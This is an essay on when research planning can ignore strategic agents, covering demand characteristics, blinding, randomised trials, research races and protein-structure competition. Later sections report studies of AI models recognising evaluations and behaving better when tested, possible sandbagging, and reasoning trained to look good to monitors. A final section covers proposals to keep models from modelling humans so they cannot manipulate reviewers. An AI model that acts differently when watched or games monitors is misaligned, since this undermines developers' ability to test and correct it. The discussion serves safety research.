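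The argument is valid, but "fixed" in the first premise has to mean that nobody chose the fact in response to the experimenter's plan. The hider's choice of compound is also fixed by the time the chemist starts asking questions, but her plan fails because he chose the compound with that plan in mind. This reading also allows the fact to change during the research, even in response to the experiments, as long as the rules governing the change don't depend on the experimenter's policy. A tumour meets this condition, and so does a culture of bacteria that becomes resistant during a study. In these cases the experimenter has to plan for a hidden state that changes, but still not for an opponent.

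One objection is that the argument takes the prior for granted. Much of what a chemist believes before an experiment comes from other people's papers, and she has to decide how far to trust them. If their mistakes are honest, she can treat each paper as an instrument with a known error rate, much as Zhao and colleagues' filter evaluates earlier runs by how well they fit the new data. If some authors want to mislead her, the limits on lies are a better guide than the rules for random errors. The argument therefore also requires that nobody has shaped her evidence with her in mind. This naturally extends the second premise from her apparatus to the papers she reads.

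Physics, chemistry, materials science, astronomy and geology most clearly satisfy all four premises, provided that a laboratory wants an answer for its own use and has already decided what to study. Wiener's physicist belongs in this group. A crystal's structure and a rock's age don't depend on how anyone plans to measure them, and the instruments follow the same laws whoever operates them. Much of molecular biology is similar, and microbiology usually qualifies under the weaker reading of the first premise.

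However, the premises apply to particular decisions, not to whole sciences. A chemist choosing the next temperature to try may satisfy all of them. She no longer satisfies the third if she is choosing a test to persuade a regulator, or the fourth if a rival may publish first.

Studies of people are harder to classify. Foster and colleagues use the same equations for a person choosing between rewards as for a hidden signal source, with θ standing for the person's preferences and some randomness in the answers. This is reasonable if the person answers each question as it comes. Because the model assumes that people behave this way, a high expected information gain is not evidence that they do. A participant who answers with the experimenter's purpose in mind may violate the second premise.

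## When the subject or the audience of an experiment is a strategic agent

If a psychologist explains her hypothesis to a participant, the participant may respond to her plan by acting differently, which a chemist's sample can't do. Researchers who publish also have to persuade readers who doubt them, so they can't stop once they have convinced themselves. In both cases, a premise of the four-premise argument fails because the experimenter is dealing with another mind.

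### Participants who guess the purpose

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that psychologists had copied their methods from physics and wrongly treated participants as passive. Participants try to work out what an experiment is for. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that convey the hypothesis, including campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. A student who takes the same test twice, with some treatment in between, will realise that the experimenter expects a change.

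Orne's group looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. They gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits and asked them to add every adjacent pair, 224 additions per sheet. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and still kept going for several hours. Afterwards, they explained the task as a test of endurance or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, but they show how much people will do because an experimenter asks.

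Orne thought that volunteers want the study to succeed and so try to behave as the hypothesis predicts. Many ask afterwards whether they ruined the experiment. In one of his own studies, the predicted effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis. Such people take account of what the experimenter wants, but they aren't adversaries, because they spoil the evidence by trying to help.

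Asking participants whether they guessed the purpose may not reveal the problem. Orne believed that they play the good subject largely without being conscious of it. Wiener similarly called hysterical patients' intention of fooling their audience "frequently unconscious". Participants who did guess also know that admitting it could disqualify their data, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data, so neither pursues the question.

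### How much difference guessing makes

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) measured the effect by telling participants what the researchers supposedly hoped to see. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. Some participants read that the researchers expected them to give more than they normally would, and others read that they were expected to give less. If these statements are stronger than any hints in ordinary instructions, and people tend to comply, then average behavior without any hints lies between the two groups' averages.

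| What participants read | Average gap between the groups, in standard deviations | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect" more, or less | 0.13 | About 0 to 0.29 |
| "You will do us a favor if" you do more, or less | 0.6 | 0.23 to 1.06 |

The gaps for the weaker wording are small, and de Quidt and colleagues conclude that the effects on typical experiments are probably modest. They also clearly found that pay makes people work harder, even with the stronger wording.

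Other evidence is less reassuring about individual studies. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. But it predicts that a new result could shift anywhere from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it, so an experimenter may not know in which direction to correct. Orne had expected some shifts away from the hypothesis, because participants who find the purpose too obvious may overcompensate in trying to be honest.

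*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that telling people the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study but not how they behaved. The three experiments had 2,254 participants in total. An experiment with a third as many would miss a difference of 0.13 standard deviations more than half the time, so these results are compatible with the small effects de Quidt and colleagues found.

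### Blinding

Psychologists often hide a study's purpose, and students know this. One of Orne's participants told him, "Psychologists always lie!" Participants may therefore disbelieve even an honest experimenter, because they are responding to the profession's general policy of concealment.

Blinding works even if participants know the plan. In a blinded drug trial, a random draw decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo, an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient. Participants may know this but not which pill they have, just as the opponent in the coin game knows the guesser's probabilities but can't predict any particular guess.

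Let e be the drug's own effect and d(b) the effect of a participant's belief b about which pill she is taking. The difference between the groups is

e + d(b₁) − d(b₀),

where b₁ is the belief in the drug group and b₀ the belief in the placebo group. Suppose the drug lowers pain by 1 point on a ten-point scale, and being sure of having taken it lowers reported pain by another 2. If everyone knows which pill they have, the groups differ by 3 points. If the trial is blinded, everyone thinks there is an even chance of having the drug. This might lower reported pain by 1 point in both groups, and the difference between them is then 1 point, the drug's own effect.

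Participants in a blinded trial can still respond to the plan. Giving the drug to 90% of them, for example, would raise hopes in both groups. But the effects of those hopes cancel when the experimenter compares the groups, so in that comparison she faces a decision against nature. The staff who hand out the pills and record the results also shouldn't know who got the drug, because their behaviour could give participants a hint.

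The method fails if side effects reveal who has the drug, or if belief changes how well the drug works instead of just adding to its effect. It also can't be used with many treatments, because nobody can disguise a year of talking therapy or a higher wage. De Quidt and colleagues suggest telling both groups that the researchers expect the same thing, which should make their beliefs more alike. In the study of pay, all the estimates they got this way were within 10% of the conventional one. Some researchers run experiments in ordinary settings where people don't know they are taking part, but this suits only certain questions.

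### Convincing a sceptical audience

Random assignment also helps persuade people who doubt a result, even though a planner with a prior never needs to randomise in a decision against nature.

Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, consider an experimenter who must decide whether a whole population should get a treatment. She has N participants, who differ in age, health and so on, and she chooses which of them to treat. Each participant then succeeds or fails. She uses the results to choose one policy for everyone, and her payoff is the population's success rate. She designs the experiment to maximise

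λ × E₀[payoff] + (1 − λ) × min over h in H of E_h[payoff].

E₀ is the average she expects under her own prior. H is a set of priors held by her audience, such as regulators or journal referees, and E_h is the average that someone with prior h would expect. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, she has only herself to convince, and the smaller λ is, the more weight she gives to satisfying the most sceptical member of the audience.

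If λ is 1, some fixed assignment is at least as good as any random one. A random assignment is a lottery over fixed assignments, so its expected payoff is an average of their payoffs and can't exceed the highest of them. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that if every participant adds useful information, one fixed assignment is strictly best for almost any prior. It remains best if λ is only slightly below 1.

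For any λ between 0 and 1, however, every optimal experiment is randomised once N is large enough. The proof compares each design with the ideal of always knowing the better policy. The best randomised design falls short of this ideal by at most √(1/N), while every fixed design falls short by more than (1 − λ)ξ, no matter how large N is. ξ is the loss some sceptic would still expect even if the experiment revealed the exact success rate of each kind of participant under the treatment they received.

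Suppose there are 100 patients, each with an even chance of recovering without the drug, and the experimenter gives the drug to the 50 youngest. One sceptic believes the drug makes no difference to the young, but that it either cures every older patient or stops them all from recovering, with equal probability. She can't learn which from the experiment, because no older patient gets the drug, so she expects a recovery rate of 1/2 whether everyone is treated or no one is. If she knew, she could expect 3/4 when the drug cures older patients and 1/2 when it doesn't, an average of 5/8. Not knowing therefore lowers the recovery rate she can expect by 1/8.

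Choosing a different 50 doesn't help, because another sceptic may have the same suspicion about whichever patients the experimenter leaves out. But if the experimenter draws the 50 at random, the first sceptic expects about 25 older patients to get the drug. Either all of them or none of them will recover, which settles the first sceptic's question.

If ξ is 1/8 and the experimenter gives equal weight to herself and the audience, any fixed design loses more than 1/16. A random design loses at most 1/16 with 256 participants, so randomising must be better in any larger sample. If she gives the audience a weight of 10%, the theorem guarantees this only above 6,400 participants.

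Banerjee and colleagues explain the result as a zero-sum game in which nature chooses the prior that does the experimenter the most harm. Randomising removes any pattern in the assignment that nature could exploit. As in the coin game, this works only if nature chooses before it sees the draw. Maximilian Kasy, who argued in 2016 that randomised trials may not be the best design, assumed that nature sees the draw first, which makes randomising useless. Real critics can also wait to see the assignment and then find something wrong with it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore point out that random assignment helps people with different priors agree on a procedure in advance, but not on the particular assignment it produces.

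The theory fits much of what researchers do. Companies run large randomised trials when they seek approval for a drug, but they often don't randomise early safety trials, which are small and where they have less of an audience to convince. A firm trying out a new machine may give it to its best team instead of choosing a team at random.

It also shows that an experimenter can plan for a sceptical audience without thinking much about other minds. The sceptics in the model hold different beliefs, but they don't respond to her or try to predict what she will do. If they all held the same prior, she could average it with her own and would again have no need to randomise. Banerjee and colleagues add that the audience can also represent her own self-doubt, which makes her problem a kind of robust planning against nature. She doesn't have to know what anyone believes, because a standard randomised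 trial comes within √(1/N) of the ideal under every prior.

To persuade a particular person, an experimenter may need to know things that can't be derived from a general theorem, such as which outcomes a regulator cares about or what a referee would accept as a fair comparison. Banerjee and colleagues also set aside the audience's suspicion that she is biasing the results on purpose.

### AI models that recognise a test

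Orne's problem also arises when developers test AI models. They test a model before releasing it, partly to learn how it will behave with real users. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell these tests from real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was practical or to assess a model, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They calculated how often a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, a measure known as AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

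The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company scored highest. The choice of records may explain part of these scores, since chats made up 76% of the tests but only 56% of real use. But a model that called every chat a test would have scored only about 0.60, so the models must have used other differences too.

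This method shows what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit if the models answer honestly, an assumption they say nobody has tested. A model disposed to hide the ability would have a reason to answer badly, so the problem the method is meant to detect could also distort its results.

Researchers can also count how often a model, unprompted, writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did this more after training against scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) and after ordinary training to make them more capable. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. *Measuring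 Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also found that such reasoning became more common across successive versions of o3.

The rate depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, found that the models mentioned a test extremely rarely. But a model may recognise a test without writing it down, so all these rates are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests.

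Recognition can also show up in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate test prompts from real ones. Its AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models studied, at whichever layer worked best. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

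### Does recognition change behaviour?

Some experiments suggest that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes one in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes a similar result from a report on one of Anthropic's Claude models, in which random changes to the activations had much smaller effects. This makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have caused the misbehaviour. Hobbhahn still considers the cause unsettled, since the suppressed features may do more than represent the possibility of a test.

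According to Jonnalagadda (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff instead edited the written reasoning of openly available models, and found that adding or removing sentences about being tested had little effect on what the models did. The two findings may be compatible, because removing such a sentence may not remove the model's recognition that it is being tested, and because the experiments used different models. Together, the findings make it likely that this recognition affects behaviour in some models, but they don't show how large or how common the effect is.

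Recognising a test may not always make models behave better. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* counted cases in which a model recognised a test of its preferences and then chose against what the prompt said the grader wanted. Such cases were rare in versions of o3. They were markedly more common in GPT-5.5, but only when the statement about the grader was in the user's message. Orne's participants sometimes went against what they thought the experimenter wanted in much the same way, although nobody has shown that the models do it for the same reason. Li and colleagues also point out that a model may behave badly because it recognises that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

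### What a passed test is worth

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes every test. An unsafe model passes every test it recognises and fails half of the rest. The table shows how likely the developers should think it is that the model is unsafe after it passes ten tests, assuming it recognises each test independently.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that an unsafe model passes all ten | Chance that the model is unsafe, given ten passes |
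|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Half | 6% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 35% | 3.7% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

If the model recognises every test, the developers learn nothing when it passes, and more tests of the same kind won't help. The liar who answers honestly whenever he recognises a check poses the same problem.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this weakens some conclusions more than others. A model that solves a hard problem without cheating can solve such problems, but one that fails may have underperformed deliberately. Tests of what a model would choose to do are affected most, because developers want to know what it does when it doesn't think it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that once models have dangerous abilities, what they would choose to do becomes as important as what they can do.

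A test that a model couldn't tell from real use would work like blinding. The model might still suspect a test, but it would be just as suspicious with real users, so its behaviour in the test would be a fair guide. Perfect blinding corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5 for telling tests from real use, and the models Li and colleagues measured scored well above that.

### Is alignment research a special case?

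Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The four-premise argument may be weakest here, because an AI system can sometimes recognise that it is being studied and may behave differently as a result. The researchers often have an audience too, since developers use test results in safety cases, arguments meant to show that a system is safe enough to release.

But the model needn't be an opponent in the formal sense. Once training has finished, it is a program with fixed code, like the chess program discussed earlier, so it is policy-invariant even if it recognises every test. It is still difficult for the researcher to predict the model's behaviour with real users from its behaviour in tests, because tests and real use may differ in exactly the respect that affects the model's behaviour.

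This changes when the history includes training. If developers use the results of their tests to decide how to train the next version, or if that version learns from published descriptions of the tests, its behaviour will partly reflect the researchers' policy. The researchers then have to consider how their choice of tests will affect the models they test later.

Much alignment research also treats models largely as natural objects. A proof about a learning algorithm doesn't depend on any model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reasoning training. Linear probes measure activations without asking the model anything. A researcher could plan much of this work without thinking about what the model expects.

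One objection is that strategic behaviour can affect even this evidence. A proof applies to a real system only if its assumptions hold there, and checking them may require tests of behaviour. Comparisons of a model before and after training usually measure behaviour too, so a change in how often the model recognises tests can look like a change in its aims. Researchers who study a model's internals often interpret a pattern of activations by seeing which behaviour goes with it.

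Training can also change the evidence. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally rewarded or penalised the written reasoning of two of its models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, during training. This may have taught them to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor, whether or not it reflects how they reached their answers. A probe's readings could become misleading in the same way if developers used them in training.

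The objection is strongest against evidence from behaviour and written reasoning, weaker against evidence from internals, and weakest against proofs. Its strength against evidence from internals largely depends on how developers use the measurements. Developers who see a worrying reading have an obvious reason to train the model until the reading disappears, but afterwards they can no longer rely on the measurement to tell whether the underlying problem has gone. To keep it useful, they have to commit in advance to leaving it out of training, even when using it would be most tempting.

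## Choosing what to research, alone and among rivals

The argument's fourth premise is that nobody else's choices change the value of the answer. This premise is most doubtful when a researcher chooses a whole project, because the project may be worth much less to her if another team publishes first. If she has no rivals, though, even a choice between risky projects is a decision against nature, and there is a simple rule for making it.

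### Ordering risky projects

Suppose a laboratory wants a cheaper way to make a chemical and has two ideas. Project A costs 15 and has a 50% chance of producing a process worth 100. Project B costs 20 and has a 20% chance of producing one worth 240. A failed project produces nothing. The lab can try one project after the other, but it will use only the better process.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) proves a rule by which the lab should start with B, even though A has the higher expected profit. If the lab could try only one project, it would expect a profit of 35 from A and 28 from B.

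Weitzman imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. She pays a cost c to open a box and find the reward X inside, and when she stops she keeps only the best reward she has found. Each box has a reservation price z, which solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)],

where E stands for the average. The right-hand side is what she can expect to gain by opening the box if she already has a reward of z. The reservation price is therefore the reward in hand at which the box is only just worth opening. For A, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z = 70. For B, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z = 140. Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

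If the lab starts with B and succeeds, it stops, because 240 is more than A's reservation price. If B fails, it tries A. Its expected profit is 28 + 0.8 × 35 = 56. If it starts with A, it will go on to B whatever happens, because even with 100 in hand, a 20% chance of gaining another 140 is worth more than B's cost of 20. Its expected profit is then 53. The lab ends up with the same process either way, but starting with B saves it the cost of A one time in five. Only B's result can change what the searcher does next, and *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) uses this difference in information to explain a similar example.

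A is still the more valuable project, and the lab should choose it if it has money for only one. Dropping A would cut the lab's expected profit from 56 to 28, while dropping B would cut it only to 35.

A project's payoff if it goes badly often has no effect on the order. If a failed A still produced a process worth 55, A's expected profit on its own would rise to 62.5, but its reservation price would still be 70, and the lab should still start with B. In Weitzman's own example, the riskier project should come first even though the safer one costs less and takes half as long, but the advantage is small, 56.3 for starting with the riskier project against 55.9 for starting with the safer one. He concluded that projects with a low probability of a high payoff should be "prime candidates for early investigation".

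If every project aims at the same prize, the lab should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one approach costs 10 and works 20% of the time, and another costs 40 and works 60% of the time. The cheap approach has a 2% chance of success per unit of cost, and the expensive one has 1.5%. Starting with the cheap one gives an expected profit of 26, compared with 24 for the other order.

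Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on his assumptions that Pandora opens one box at a time, can't abandon a box halfway, and learns nothing from one box about the others. If the success of A would make B more promising, trying A also has value for what it reveals about B, which is part of what expected information gain measures. Weitzman knew of no simple rule for that case.

The order in which Pandora opens the boxes doesn't affect what is inside them, so her environment is policy-invariant. She doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour, but she may have to think about other people if they can open the same boxes.

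### Two teams and two methods

Suppose two teams are trying to solve the same problem, and each has time for only one of two methods. The prize is worth 1, and the teams share it equally if both succeed. If they use the same method, they succeed or fail together; otherwise, their results are independent.

Let p be the chance that a team's method works and q the chance that its rival's does. If both use the same method, each team expects p/2 of the prize. If they use different methods, the team expects p(1 − q/2), because it loses half the prize when both succeed. The table gives one team's expected share when the better method works with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.3 or 0.5.

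| Team's choice | Other method 0.3, rival on better method | Other method 0.3, rival on other method | Other method 0.5, rival on better method | Other method 0.5, rival on other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better method | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Other method | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

When the other method has a 0.3 chance, the better method is dominant. Both teams use it without having to predict what their rival will do, and someone solves the problem with probability 0.6. A coordinator would assign one team to each method, raising the probability to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72.

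When the other method has a 0.5 chance of working, each team does best to use whichever method its rival doesn't. A team should choose the other method only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to choose the better one. If both teams choose the better method with 80% probability, neither can gain by changing, but they often end up on the same method, and someone solves the problem only 66% of the time. This would rise to 80% if they always used different methods.

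Both teams would gain by agreeing to work on different methods. Each expects 0.33 when they randomise, but when they divide the methods, one expects 0.45 and the other 0.35. They would still disagree about who gets the better method. A team that can convincingly announce that it has started on the better method will do well, because its rival's best response is to take the other. In the coin game, by contrast, a player had to keep each guess hidden.

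### Credit and the division of labour

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked how a scientific community should divide its people among rival methods and theories. In his example, chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule can either study it with X-rays or build models and guess. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses it, and they still haven't found the structure.

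Kitcher supposed that n people working on method i will find the answer with probability

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where pᵢ is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly effort pays off. Each extra person adds less than the last. He also assumed that at most one of the methods can deliver the answer. With N people in all, the community has the best chance if the number on the first method is

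n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k,

as long as this is less than N. Suppose p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3 and k is 0.1. A community of 20 should put 13 people on the better method and seven on the other, which gives it a 59% chance of finding the answer, compared with 52% if everyone uses the better method. A community of five should put everyone on the better method, because the fifth person still adds more there than the first would add to the other.

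The answer changes if a method needs many people before it makes much progress. In Kitcher's second model, the community should staff both methods fully if each needs less than half the workforce. If a single method can make use of everyone, they should all work on the better one.

Kitcher applied the same reasoning to theories. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thought this was better for geology than everyone giving up, even if du Toit was unreasonable to persist.

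A community needs some way to get people to work on the less promising method. Kitcher asked whether scientists with "baser motives" might serve it better than those who care only about the truth. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* summarises his argument that scientists who want credit will more often choose neglected but plausible ideas, because pioneers get more recognition. If the two methods have chances of success of 0.6 and 0.5, and each team uses the one it considers best, both teams will choose the first. A team that wants credit will switch to the second if it knows that the other team has chosen the first.

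Under science's priority rule, credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first, however close others were. The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way of distributing effort among research programmes for society's benefit. If a funder instead paid the full prize to every team that succeeded, both teams would use the 0.6 method, since a rival's success wouldn't reduce their own reward. With only one prize, they have a reason to try different methods.

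But the reason to switch may not be strong enough. If the better method works with probability p, a team whose rival is using it will switch only if the other method's chance is more than p/(2 − p), which is about 0.43 when p is 0.6. The community gains from a split if the other method has any chance of working. A grant for the weaker method could close this gap. If that method has a 0.3 chance, a grant worth a little over 0.09 of the prize would move one team. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues more generally that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand.

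Kitcher assumed that everyone can recognise whether an answer is correct. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defence of the priority rule also depends on strong assumptions about whether other scientists can replicate findings. If a scientist can win the credit with a careless result before anyone checks it, the priority rule rewards speed as well as a good choice of method.

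### Races to solve protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this problem in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In their model, a scientist chooses how much to invest in starting a project and then how long to work on it. More time improves the quality, but a rival may publish first. She chooses the working time m that maximises

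e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂].

P is the project's potential and Q(m) is its quality after time m. The first factor discounts later results at rate r. π is the chance that she finishes first, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of credit for coming first and second. She can't see whether she has a rival or how far the rival has got, but in equilibrium she correctly estimates the probability that she has one. Important projects attract more entrants, so scientists working on them face a greater risk of losing the race and stop sooner. Hill and Stein therefore predicted that researchers would do their worst work on the most important projects.

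Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, to which researchers worldwide submit the structures they find. They selected 20,434 structures found with X-rays, keeping only the first for each protein. The data bank checks each structure for the level of detail in the data, the fit between the proposed structure and data held back for testing, and implausible angles in the protein chain. Hill and Stein combined these measures into a quality index. To estimate each protein's potential, they used facts known in advance, such as the species it came from and how many papers had already discussed it, to predict how many citations its structure would receive.

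They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, leaving out the work of certain publicly funded groups.

| | Difference at high potential |
|---|---|
| Chance of a race | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% |
| Time from X-ray data to submission | About 2½ months shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arises because important proteins are harder to work on. When they adjusted for the size of each structure, which predicts quality well, the gap shrank by only about 10%. They also compared these structures with those from structural-genomics groups, which the US government and others funded to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other researchers, so they had less reason to worry about being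 first. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. The difference between the two slopes suggests that competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

This comparison is more convincing than the first, but it is valid only if any hidden difficulty of important proteins affects both kinds of researchers equally. That isn't certain, because the publicly funded groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins. On the other hand, if these groups also raced a little, 0.4 is too low.

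Hill and Stein surveyed 309 structural biologists about imaginary projects with randomly assigned details. Those told that their project was likely to appear in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for a middling journal. Those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that one was unlikely. Their answers about quality checks differed by only 3.4%. A larger survey found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered, though fewer than one in ten of the researchers contacted gave complete answers, and people may not do what they say they would.

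Later teams made up about three-quarters of the quality lost to rushing, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The estimate leaves out the benefit of having a rough structure sooner, and a rough structure may be all a biologist needs to understand what a protein does.

### When can a planner treat rivals as nature?

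In Hill and Stein's model, the rival affects the scientist's choice only through π, her chance of finishing first. If a scientist can estimate that chance without considering how her rivals would respond to a change in her policy, she can plan as though they were part of nature.

This is often reasonable if the rivals are many and small. Suppose 100 teams face the choice between methods with chances of 0.6 and 0.5, and everyone who succeeds shares the prize equally. If 60 teams use the first method and 40 the second, a team on the first expects

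0.3/60 + 0.3/100 = 0.008

of the prize. The first term covers the 30% chance that only its method works, and the second the 30% chance that both do. A team on the second method expects 0.2/40 + 0.3/100, which is also 0.008. A newcomer who finds 70 teams on the first method and 30 on the second should join the 30. It only has to count the others, because its arrival barely changes their prospects. The wheat farmer who takes the market price as given is in the same position.

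A large field can also divide its labour better than a small one. If the second method has only a 0.3 chance of success, neither of two teams will use it, but in equilibrium 22 of 100 teams will, because the first method is so crowded.

Small rivals may still respond to a large planner. Suppose a consortium that produces hundreds of structures a year publishes a list of the proteins it will study next. Each university laboratory is too small to affect the consortium's plans, but dozens of them may drop those proteins at once if they believe the list. If the consortium often abandons its targets, they may ignore the list. Because the laboratories respond to what they expect the consortium to do, the consortium has to treat its own policy as one of the causes of their behaviour.

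When a scientist has only a few rivals, a forecast of what they will produce may be enough. Suppose she could publish now and receive credit worth 80, or spend six more months improving her work and receive 100, but only 50 if a rival publishes first. If h is the chance that a rival does, waiting is worth 100 − 50h on average, so she should wait if h is below 40%. If past races give a good estimate of h, she can use it as Kadane and Larkey proposed for any opponent, without knowing what the rival wants or believes.

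She also needs to know how much credit the loser gets. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that losing a race made teams only 2.6% less likely to publish, though winners received more attention. If coming second brought her 75 instead of 50, she should wait unless h were above 80%.

Forecasts of this kind can fail when the rival makes them too. Suppose two teams have each used the better method in 90% of past contests, and they now face methods with chances of success of 0.6 and 0.5. A team that expects its rival to choose the better method with 90% probability should switch to the weaker one. If the rival reasons the same way from the same record, it will switch too. Both teams will then use the weaker method, each with an expected share of 0.25, the lowest in that part of the table. The record was accurate, but it covered only contests from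 before both teams used it to plan.

A planner that values the answer and not the credit can often ignore the race. A drug company that needs a protein's structure may be glad to use anyone's. In the example of the six-month wait, it would lose nothing by coming second, so it would have no reason to hurry. If a rival succeeds, the company may get the structure without doing the work. But the structure may not be good enough, since about 35% of those from researchers outside the publicly funded groups were less detailed than Hill and Stein say drug design requires.

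Yet when a planner gives up credit, its best choice can depend more on what its rival does. When the two methods had a 0.6 and a 0.3 chance of success, a team that wanted credit did best with the better method whatever its rival did. A team that only wants someone to solve the problem does best with whichever method its rival isn't using. If the rival has chosen the better method, using the other raises the chance of a solution from 0.6 to 0.72.

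A team with no interest in credit loses nothing by letting a rival choose a method first, so it can ask which method the rival is using and take the other. But scientists racing for credit often keep their work secret, and the team may then have to predict the rival's choice from what the rival wants and what it expects others to do.

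## Whether an AI research planner can be limited to decisions against nature

Designers have proposed several ways to build a research assistant that is good at science but bad at outwitting people. Some would keep knowledge of people out of the system, and others would change how the system uses that knowledge.

### Keeping minds out of the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a "behaviorist genie". A genie, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines the behaviorist version as one that its designers have prevented from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list of models allows. It could still understand materials and machines extremely well, but it would struggle to manipulate its programmers. It would also find it harder to improve itself, because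 it wouldn't understand AI minds either.

The designers would need to know whenever the system was modelling a person, and people affect many things. According to Arbital, the designers would have to catch even indirect cases, such as a forecast of bridge traffic that contains only numbers of cars but depends on human choices. Alternatively, they could use known algorithms that can't improve themselves, and have people approve each new subject the system studies. That would take constant vigilance, especially if the system tried to open a new subject involving people every second.

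Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that a system's work would also be easier to check if the system had no model of people. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and the design looks good to its reviewers. Their approval is fair evidence that the design is good if the AI knows only about transport, but it is weaker evidence if the AI also knows what reviewers like, because the design may then be convincing without being good.

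Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve every good design and a tenth of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 91% of the time. But if the AI can tell which bad designs will get past the reviewers and produces no other bad ones, an approved design is good only 50% of the time, the same as with no review. Similarly, a liar who can choose lies that checks will miss is caught less often than someone who makes random errors.

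Even if the AI has no model of people, the review isn't fully independent. If developers adjust the AI each time reviewers reject a design, they may end up with a version whose flaws the reviewers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions, not throughout the AI's search for a design. They also worry that a bug could do more harm in a system that models people accurately than in one that models only puzzles, because the first is already close to a system that manipulates people.

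Under Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI" proposal, developers would train such a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it reasoned about nothing else. It might still do very valuable work on problems such as protein folding. Hubinger pointed out that the system could get around the restriction by building another model that did reason about the outside world. The system also couldn't do alignment research, because its safety would depend on never reasoning about people, including how to align AI systems with them.

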